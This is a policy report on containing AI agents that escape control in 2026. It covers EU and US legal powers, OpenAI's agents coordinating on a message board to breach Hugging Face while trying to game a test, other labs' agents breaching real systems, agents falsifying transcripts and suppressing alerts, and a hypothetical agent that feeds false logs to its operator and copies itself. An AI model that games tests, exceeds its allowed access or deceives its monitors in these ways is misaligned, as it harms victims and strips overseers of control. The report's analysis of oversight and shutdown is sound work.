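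On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. That was 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By early December, no evaluation under Article 92 and no request to restrict or recall a model seems to have followed. This pace is reasonable for investigating incidents that are already over, but it is little evidence of how the office would handle one still under way.

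The investigation also raised a more basic doubt about whether the Act covers escapes from tests at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers companies' internal tests. Herbosch, a member of the scientific panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

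Whether a developer has to report an escape may depend on which model escapes. Arnold and Llerena report that the Hugging Face agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI hadn't released. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for reporting nothing. The developer in the example has a weaker argument because its model is already on sale. This gap for unreleased models matters because companies usually test their most capable models for months before selling them.

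The AI Office doesn't appear to have published a crisis protocol. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes the "structures and competencies" the Commission set up for enforcement and calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice. The paper mentions no duty officer, emergency phone line or rule for alerting national governments. An internal protocol may exist, but companies that haven't seen it, such as a hosting company in Poland, couldn't follow it.

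### The crisis arrangements

The EU's crisis arrangements mostly help national governments work together, because those governments keep the most important powers. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. National governments also control the police, the courts and any emergency powers to seize property or cut off a network.

The EU's top crisis procedure is the Council's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The Council is made up of ministers from the member states, which take turns holding its presidency for six months. The presidency can activate IPCR at one of two levels. The lower level is for sharing information, while full activation also brings together ambassadors, EU officials and outside experts to prepare decisions. The EU used both levels for COVID-19. Like the British arrangements, IPCR can start before officials know what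 caused a crisis.

The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels is IPCR's round-the-clock contact point. It usually matches a country's request for help with offers from other countries, such as firefighting aircraft or field hospitals. It could send generators to Poland if the copies damaged the power grid, but it has no authority to switch off a server.

For cyberattacks there is a more specific plan, the cyber crisis blueprint that the Council adopted in June 2025. It is a recommendation and binds nobody. It divides the response into three levels:

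- At the technical level, national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) share information about an attack through the CSIRTs network.
- At the operational level, the heads of national cyber crisis authorities coordinate through a network called EU-CyCLONe and advise political leaders.
- At the political level, ministers take over, if necessary through IPCR.

The blueprint also recommends regular exercises. It builds on the NIS 2 directive of 2022, the EU's main cybersecurity law, which defines an incident by its effect on data and services. An intruder doesn't have to be human, so the EU's cybersecurity rules suit an escaped AI agent better than one might expect. Under a 2025 law, governments can also call on a reserve of private incident-response firms.

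Cybersecurity officials still think of AI mainly as a tool for attackers. Virkkunen warned in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can produce a way to exploit a software flaw within minutes or hours, whereas a major vulnerability can cost over €1 million on the grey market. She was describing models that people use "against us". A plan for that danger also helps with an agent that attacks by itself, until officials need to know what the model can do. Staff at the AI Office and the developer could tell them.

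### Two copies in two countries

The table follows the example from the developer's discovery to the end of the emergency. "None apparent" means that no EU body seems to have published a procedure for that step.

| Step | Who is told | By when | Who may order what | Public procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the copies | The AI Office; national authorities "as appropriate" | 5 days; 2 if they irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure | The Commission can demand more information from the developer | AI Act and Code of Practice |
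| The AI Office alerts the two governments | Dutch and Polish cyber authorities | No deadline | The AI Office can't give them orders | None apparent |
| Someone warns the hosting companies | The owners of the servers | No deadline | Each company can switch off its own machines | None apparent |
| A hosting company reports an incident | Its national CSIRT or cyber authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | That authority can give the company binding instructions | NIS 2, for significant incidents |
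| National teams compare evidence | The CSIRTs network | No fixed deadline | Nobody | Cyber blueprint |
| Governments coordinate | EU-CyCLONe, then IPCR | When the effects are serious enough | Each government, under its own laws | Cyber blueprint and IPCR rules |
| The Commission acts against the model | The developer | No fixed deadline | The Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall | AI Act, with no emergency version |
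| Someone confirms that no copies remain | Unclear | No deadline | Nobody named | None apparent |

The second step is the weakest. The AI Act makes the developer responsible for telling national authorities, and an American company may not know which Polish office to call. The authorities that enforce the AI Act may also differ from those that handle cyberattacks. The July amendments require the AI Office to pass on incident reports "promptly", but only for high-risk systems, and only to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the American company had its representative in Ireland, under a similar rule the AI Office would have to alert Ireland, but not the Netherlands or Poland, where the copies were running.

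The Commission could bridge this gap informally. It takes part in EU-CyCLONe and is an observer in the CSIRTs network, so someone at the AI Office could ask a colleague who works with those networks to alert them. Whether that happened would depend on personal contacts between staff.

The fastest way to stop the copies is probably for the developer to phone the hosting companies, which can disconnect a customer's server in minutes without a government order. A careful company might refuse to act on a stranger's word until an official confirmed the story, which leads back to the second step.

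How the copies got onto the servers also matters. If they broke in, the hosting companies have suffered an incident and may have to report it within 24 hours. If an agent rented the servers with a valid payment card, the companies' own data and services are unharmed, so they might have nothing to report under NIS 2, and their national authority would have weaker grounds for instructing them to act. Dutch or Polish police could perhaps seize the machines under criminal law, but prosecutors would have to explain which crime they suspected when no person had given the agent its orders.

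The responsible authority may be in another country, because under NIS 2 a cloud or data-centre company generally answers to the member state where it has its main EU establishment. Officials in Luxembourg may supervise the company that owns a server in Warsaw, so two copies of a model on different servers could easily involve four governments. The directive requires these authorities to help one another, but it sets no deadline short enough for an agent that can move to a new server in the meantime.

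The political level might not become involved until late. NIS 2 counts an incident as large-scale if it overwhelms one country or has a "significant impact" on at least two. The copies are in two countries but have had no significant impact in either. EU-CyCLONe could still discuss them as a potential large-scale incident if someone had told its members. The presidency could also activate IPCR early, but it would have to persuade other governments that the copies were already an emergency.

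Even if both hosting companies shut down their copies by Monday evening, officials would still have to find out whether there was a third, perhaps on a server outside the EU. The developer's logs may show where the weights went first, but not where the copies sent them next. If nobody can establish that, the incident may already be irreversible, and the Commission would have to decide whether the developer can keep selling the same model to European customers while a copy could still be running elsewhere.

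## How governments and companies responded to the agent break-outs of 2026

The break-outs of 2026 tested governments and companies much as an unannounced exercise would, though without a written scenario or evaluators. People had to notice that an agent had broken out, stop it, warn the victims and decide whom in government to call. The July attack on Hugging Face has the fullest public record, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators each published an account.

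### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. To measure their full abilities, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and it relied on sandboxes to contain the agents. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given one looked for a way to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, communicated on an improvised message board. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of the first message. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

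People reacted much more slowly. Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in late August:

- About 26 May: An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- 5 July: After an internal server that supplied the agents with software had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
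- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight.
- 11 July: Agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. The attack went on until 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in. It had already removed the intruder and told law enforcement, but didn't know whose agent it was.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
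- 19 July: A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own research systems.
- 20 July: Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI blocked the test from running.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI took nine days after the first data theft to connect the attack to its own agents. It might have taken longer if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, because the 19 July alert came from separate activity against OpenAI itself.

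The June alert is the most useful one for anyone writing an emergency procedure, because the tool raised the alarm and staff correctly identified the source, but they let the test continue. The agents' behaviour may have looked fairly normal to them during a hacking test. They had no escalation threshold that required them to stop the test and tell somebody more senior.

The restart in July was a second failure. OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found another within two days of the server's return. The leaders of the incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. They could hardly have judged whether a restart was safe without knowing that the agents were working together.

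### Who stopped the attack, and whom they told

Hugging Face did most of the work of stopping the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. An AI system that sorts security alerts had helped it notice the intruder. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days.

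Hugging Face first tried to analyze the incident with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. A government response team would probably run into the same problem, so it needs a capable model that it has already checked and can run itself.

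The attack may also have faded partly for reasons unrelated to the defences. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but couldn't establish why. Activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July. Hugging Face therefore may not have had to keep defending against all the agents it faced at the peak.

Hugging Face, the victim, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relays reporting by Reuters. The FBI therefore first heard about the attack from a company that didn't know which model was responsible or who had developed it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI later said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but OpenAI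 doesn't seem to have said when.

Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised on 16 July that its agent was responsible, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI gave the date as 20 July. If the sources are right, OpenAI already knew when it called as a customer on 17 July. METR's investigation can't settle the date, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the company had conducted its own investigation.

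No published account describes a government agency helping to stop the attack, which was over before anybody outside OpenAI could have known what it was. KQED explains that OpenAI didn't have to report it to California, its home state, because the state's law sets a high threshold for harm and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and a British government laboratory

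Anthropic discovered its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. On 23 July it began to review records of past tests and suspended all its hacking tests, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company went through 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had each got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

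These agents reached real systems without breaking out of their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left it connected to the internet. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one case, a model had orders to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked them.

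In late July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind and Meta had not disclosed any similar incidents, but cautioned that they might still have had some. By 8 August, Meta had disclosed that its AI had breached an outside firm during security testing. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Johnson cites. Much less is publicly known about how these two companies responded.

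In one case a government body was running the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute, which will help build Britain's planned specialist capability, therefore has some first-hand experience of an agent that exceeded its instructions.

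### The email to a general inbox

In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal test, and had taken actions the company didn't intend. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public as well as public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Compton's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026).

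OpenAI discovered in August that its agent had entered an Australian government system. On 10 September it emailed a general inbox at an Australian government agency, according to *As rogue AI agents target governments* (Siew, 2026). By then OpenAI had spent weeks publicly dealing with the Hugging Face attack and had promised to improve its incident response, but it still seems to have had no agreed way to contact a government whose system its agent had entered.

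Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and promised legal consequences. A task force began investigating what the agent had accessed and whether it had affected other systems. OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

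Siew also cites a New York Times report from the same week that OpenAI's agents had "meddled" with US government websites over several months. OpenAI said its technology had behaved in "unexpected and concerning ways" but that the incidents weren't security breaches. Whether an incident counts as a breach affects which reporting duties apply, and here the company made that judgement about the government's websites.

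### The delays side by side

No date seems to be public for the blank cells.

| Incident | Began | Operator found out | Operator told the victim | First report to authorities | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July |
| OpenAI and the Australian portal | June | August | 10 September | 10 September | By 24 September |
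| Anthropic, earliest of three | April | 23–30 July | | | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | | | | | 4 August |
| Meta | | | | | By 8 August |
| Google | | | | | By 16 October |

Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident and at most a week to publish it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. In both cases, nearly all the delay came before the company knew what had happened. Legal deadlines wouldn't have shortened that delay, because California's 15-day limit and the five-day limit in the EU's code start only once the company knows. A deadline would have helped more in Australia, where OpenAI knew for at least ten days, and perhaps nearly six weeks, before it sent the email.

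The public dates also show that much depended on OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Anthropic started looking two days later because OpenAI had gone public, and Meta's disclosure followed within three weeks. An authority that received confidential reports could prompt such searches deliberately by telling every developer what to look for.

### Letters, hearings and a lawsuit

Congress's first response was a letter on 31 July, in which the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the attack as it happened. They also raised the problem of safety filters hindering defenders, which had held up Hugging Face.

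Chris Painter told Congress in October that companies leave monitoring almost entirely to AI systems because people can't read all the data. This helps explain why detection failed so often. Cybersecurity experts told Johnson that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring works best.

METR had the same problem in its own investigation. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A government investigator with a legal right to a company's logs would still need a way to check that an agent hadn't altered them.

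METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of its judgement calls. It has since called for independent investigations with fuller access, including permission to run the models involved and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

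State governments used older legal tools. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material about the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Park reports that the White House was seeking voluntary cooperation on the same day. Three weeks later, Alabama announced a subpoena, an order to supply evidence (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). These measures could help establish what had happened, but none was designed to contain an incident.

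California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law, a legal concept much older than California's AI legislation. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices.

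Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The dates in OpenAI's own report partly support this, at least for July, because staff had already seen agents misuse the same server twice. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since.

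The suit could affect emergency planning even if it takes years. If a court holds a company responsible for failing to act on early warnings, other companies will have a financial reason to stop a test when in doubt. But OpenAI's lawyers now have to answer for a report that listed the company's missed alerts in unusual detail, so the next company may publish less unless the law requires it to report or protects what it discloses.

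### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. It also delayed its planned Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic paused some training and strengthened its security procedures, as the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records.

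OpenAI's new rules for alerts address the mistake of 27 June. Its monitors now examine models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June they could continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop.

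OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. The company improved that monitoring after studying this attack, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which would make a 30-minute rule of little use.

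OpenAI is also writing an escalation protocol for misbehaving models, which will rank incidents by severity and set out who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. The protocol covers telling affected parties "where appropriate". OpenAI's published description doesn't mention telling a government, although the company wrote it after an incident that the FBI first heard about from the victim.

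### Whether the response worked

Some security professionals would say that ordinary incident response coped, and the Hugging Face case is good evidence for this. The company found the intruder, removed it and warned its users within days, before it knew whose agent had broken in. Closing the way in and replacing stolen credentials worked as they would have against a human hacker. The agents took some internal data and four private collections of code, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. Albanese described the data held on the Australian portal as non-sensitive. There are no reports that anyone was hurt in these incidents.

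Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It had AI specialists, an automated system for sorting alerts and enough hardware to run a large model of its own. A hospital or a small water company would probably have none of these. The agents were looking for ways to pass a test, which gave them less reason to do damage. They were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, and an agent with a destructive aim could have done more damage in that time.

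The more critical reading is that companies found out late, chose what to disclose and left governments as onlookers. The dates leave little doubt that companies found out late, but the record on disclosure is more mixed. OpenAI published the times of its own failures to the minute, and Anthropic looked for incidents that nobody had accused it of. But OpenAI disclosed the affected platforms in stages. It named Hugging Face on 21 July and revealed a week later that its agents had also compromised accounts on other platforms, while the Australian government waited until September. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared what the two companies had published by late July.

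Governments were onlookers, which isn't always a failure. An official who had known everything on 12 July might reasonably have left a break-in at one technology company to that company's security staff. The stronger complaint is that officials never had the chance to decide whether to step in. If OpenAI had reported the June alert to CISA, the agency could have warned other companies the agents might reach. In Australia, the agent had entered a government's own system, and that government found out only when the agent's developer wrote to it.

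On balance, the critics are right about detection and notification, but containment went fairly well once a competent victim noticed the intruder. The incidents did little to test the federal cyber plan, COBR or the EU's crisis arrangements, since no government seems to have activated them.

The break-outs can't show how a government would deal with an agent that its developer can't or won't stop. Every agent ran on computers its operator controlled, and the operators wanted to stop the agents once they knew about the break-outs. No company refused an order to shut an agent down, and no published account describes an agent running a copy of its own model elsewhere.

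OpenAI took more than a week to finish shutting down the models, even though it owned them and the computers, had outside experts helping, and could switch off anything it found. It first had to find out what was running. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July they found another version from the same family still running.

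## Whether authorities could stop a model once it is running

A government would usually be in a worse position than OpenAI was in July 2026, because it wouldn't own the hardware and the developer might be unable or unwilling to help. Most of what officials could do depends on knowing where the model is running.

### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), written for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, examines whether American authorities could cut off electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. The paper places cutting the power last of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise.

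| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect the agent from networks and cancel its passwords | The developer or a cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control |
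| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is itself compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | The companies that carry the data centre's traffic | Officials have to reach many companies, and one missed connection is a problem; the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | A utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent has computing power abroad |

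Private companies carry out the first five steps, and even at the sixth a utility would probably do the switching, so officials would mostly have to persuade or compel others to act. The early steps have also started to look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents under test may be able to evade monitoring, and note that agents have already used accounts their operators didn't know about.

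Companies are working hardest on the first three steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a company can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many machines, so no single switch stops them. Companies are therefore experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the human judgement that let the test continue after the June alert, but they would work only on machines that OpenAI controls.

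A company may also be reluctant to shut down its own model. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of revenue. It adds that they have explained away earlier warning signs, for instance by deciding that a model was too incompetent to have succeeded. The events of 2026 only partly support this. OpenAI let its test keep running in June, but after the attack it gave up the research model that was behind most of the activity. That model wasn't on sale, so giving it up probably cost the company less than withdrawing a popular product would have.

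Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might all fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's own monitoring against the developer, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. The last could happen even without a clever adversary, in any company or government that hasn't set an escalation threshold. Colgan and colleagues warn that the four failures could easily happen together, because a capable system working against its operators could deceive or pressure the people who would otherwise stop it.

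### An agent in a rented data centre

The main example is a deliberately undramatic case in which a moderately capable system is running in an identifiable place and its developer can't shut it down. The law matters most in cases like this, because officials might disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened, and the company would deal with a minor incident itself.

In the example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model whose weights the developer has not published. The firm trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased data-centre capacity. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more accounts for itself, so nobody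 has a complete list of what it can reach. It also starts extracting payments, presented as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders. The firm notices nothing because the agent feeds it false logs.

This rules out the first three steps. The firm's monitoring shows nothing, nobody has a list of the passwords to cancel, and the developer can't switch the agent off. An order like the one that withdrew two Anthropic models in June 2026 wouldn't reach the agent either, since the developer isn't running it.

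The data centre's operator is then probably the best hope. It knows which customer leases which machines and could disconnect them within minutes. But it would be cutting off a paying customer with verified billing details, perhaps because of a phone call from a hospital it had never dealt with. A prudent operator would ask for something official. If officials had nothing to send, they would have to find a legal power while the agent kept moving through other organisations.

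### Backup power and the problem of finding the machines

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent in their example has a known address, so locating it isn't a problem. Backup power still is, because large data centres have equipment designed to keep them running when the grid fails.

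The study cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Grid authorities have described similar events in Virginia, where data centres left the grid after a disturbance. PJM, the grid operator there, recorded sudden losses of about 1,500 megawatts of demand from such events in July 2024 and February 2025, and a much larger loss on 22 July 2026.

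NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that a failed component on one power line caused six voltage drops within 82 seconds in July 2024. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds. The utilities did not disconnect any customers, but the data centres' own controls moved them onto backup power.

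That switch usually happens in two stages. Batteries take over instantly and power the computers long enough for a generator to start if the grid stays down. Some sites use a spinning flywheel coupled to a diesel engine instead of batteries. Many data centres in the 2024 event also had controls that counted disturbances. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the site moved to backup power and stayed there until somebody reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand remained off the grid for hours.

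An official who cut the grid connection would have to wait for the backup generators to run out of fuel or send somebody into the building to stop them. Anyone who can get in to stop the generators can probably switch off the servers directly, which would be more precise. Cutting the supply from outside makes most sense when nobody can get into the building, but the servers may then keep running for hours or days.

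The July 2026 event is more encouraging about how a shutdown would affect other electricity users. PJM lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand without warning, the largest such loss in its history. The first data centres to disconnect caused voltage to rise, which made a second group disconnect. Operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, with no significant effect on reliability. The grid could probably cope with losing one large data centre, particularly if officials warned grid operators first.

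Regulators are writing electricity rules for data centres, but the aim is to keep them connected to the grid, not to cut them off. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, ordered NERC, the grid reliability body, to prepare enforceable standards for large computing sites. The grid operator PJM wants data centres to stay connected through minor disturbances. None of this would prevent a data centre's backup generator from starting if authorities cut the power.

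### The legal routes to a shutdown

If private firms won't act, the realistic legal option, according to Colgan and colleagues, is to ask a judge to order the data centre's operator to switch off the machines. American judges can sometimes issue temporary orders within a day, but somebody has to find a legal basis, choose a defendant and bring evidence. In the example, the firm's own records would show that its agent was behaving normally. The victims would have better evidence, but it would be spread across a few hundred organisations, many of which might not yet know they were victims.

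Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports the study's findings that electricity law makes no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and that lawmakers did not foresee that something happening by itself inside a computing facility could affect people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

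The US government has emergency powers over electricity, but they are poorly suited to stopping an AI model. In October 2026, a federal order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to their backup supplies if necessary to prevent blackouts, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). Officials can evidently arrange to take a data centre off the grid quickly. But the order was written on the assumption that the computers would keep running, and in a control incident officials would want them to stop.

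In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against an emergency order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open after its planned retirement (Frazier, 2026, *Court kills Trump's emergency coal order*). The court called the emergency provision in the Federal Power Act "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" and found no real emergency. An uncontrolled AI agent in hospital networks would be a more convincing emergency than the retirement of an old coal plant. Still, Congress wrote the provision mainly to deal with electricity shortages, and a lawyer for the data centre would quickly cite this ruling.

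Forcing a network disconnection is no easier. A large data centre may have connections to many carriers, and officials would have to reach all of them. Colgan and colleagues regard the available legal powers as unsuitable, untested or both. European authorities have somewhat stronger powers, since they can give binding instructions to a hosting company that has suffered a significant incident. Britain could try emergency regulations, but its ministers have refused a dedicated shutdown power.

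In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu and others have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to the German broadcaster DW, a company would have to disable or throttle various technical processes to stop its agent. The act would therefore make the third step a legal duty. That would help if the developer were unwilling to act, but probably not in the case of the rented data centre, where the developer has no control over the agent.

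The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would itself be dangerous. A remote switch that can stop an AI system used by thousands of hospitals is also a target for anyone who wants to stop those hospitals from working. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown, or someone to be physically present, would reduce that danger but also slow down a legitimate order.

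Colgan and colleagues instead criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism is fair for much of the American debate, but it applies less to the clause that Lord Clement-Jones proposed in Britain, which would have made companies install shutdown equipment and practise receiving an order.

### Copies that nobody can recall

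The discussion so far has assumed that the model is running in one place and that a successful shutdown would end the incident. A shutdown would not end an irreversible incident, in which copies are out of reach, the harm is permanent, or essential services depend on the system. These problems can occur separately and call for different preparations.

Copies of a model can end up outside the developer's control in several ways. The developer may have published the weights, which is how Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without the developer's permission. For the same reason, a government can't get every copy withdrawn by ordering the developer to do it. Someone may also steal weights that a company meant to keep secret, or an agent may move them without instructions. A developer can also lawfully license a model to a customer that runs it privately, as in the Brown example. A contract might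 let the developer demand that copy back, but it wouldn't stop a copy that was already running.

These routes leave authorities with different problems. Most copies of an open-weight model are doing harmless work for ordinary users. If one of them causes a control incident, officials can stop that agent by the usual steps, but they can't stop other people from setting up the same model in the same way, so they would have to warn other users about the fault. A stolen copy is held by a person who wants to keep it, and the police know how to look for thieves. The theft isn't itself a control incident, but it could lead to one if the thief lost control of the model. If an agent has moved the weights without instructions, there may be no person holding the copy for police to find, and officials can't assume that the copy will stay where it is.

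Preventing theft is therefore one of the few measures that clearly help with irreversibility. Somani and colleagues want governments to strengthen protection of algorithmic techniques as well as model weights. Someone who has stolen a company's methods could train a similar model without taking the weights.

### Why a copy is hard to find

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training involves processing an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, which are numbers. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. Running the finished model takes about two, because the weights no longer have to be adjusted.

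A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for training and about 2 × 10¹¹ for each token it produced afterwards. Training it would therefore take as much computation as producing 30 trillion tokens. An agent producing a million tokens a day would need about 80,000 years to produce that many.

The developer also wants to finish training within months, so it needs thousands of chips working at once. Running the model only requires enough chips to hold the weights in memory and work at a useful speed. At one byte per weight, the invented model fits on one or two of the best AI chips. The largest frontier models need considerably more, perhaps one or several racks of specialised equipment. This is compatible with Matt Tait's view that such models can't run on ordinary computers, but a rack takes up very little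 of a data centre.

The search therefore widens from the few places that could have trained the model to all those that could run it, which Colgan and colleagues describe as more numerous, smaller and less visible. A new training centre may need its own power connection, which planners and utilities will know about for years, but a copy on leased machines looks like any other customer. Investigators may have only unusual traffic or an unpaid bill to go on.

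The study also acknowledges that some agents seem able to transfer quickly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Tait could still be right, because an agent consists of both a model and the software around it. If the software runs on a laptop while the model stays in a data centre, shutting down the model stops the agent wherever its software has gone. Responders would need to know early which of the two had moved.

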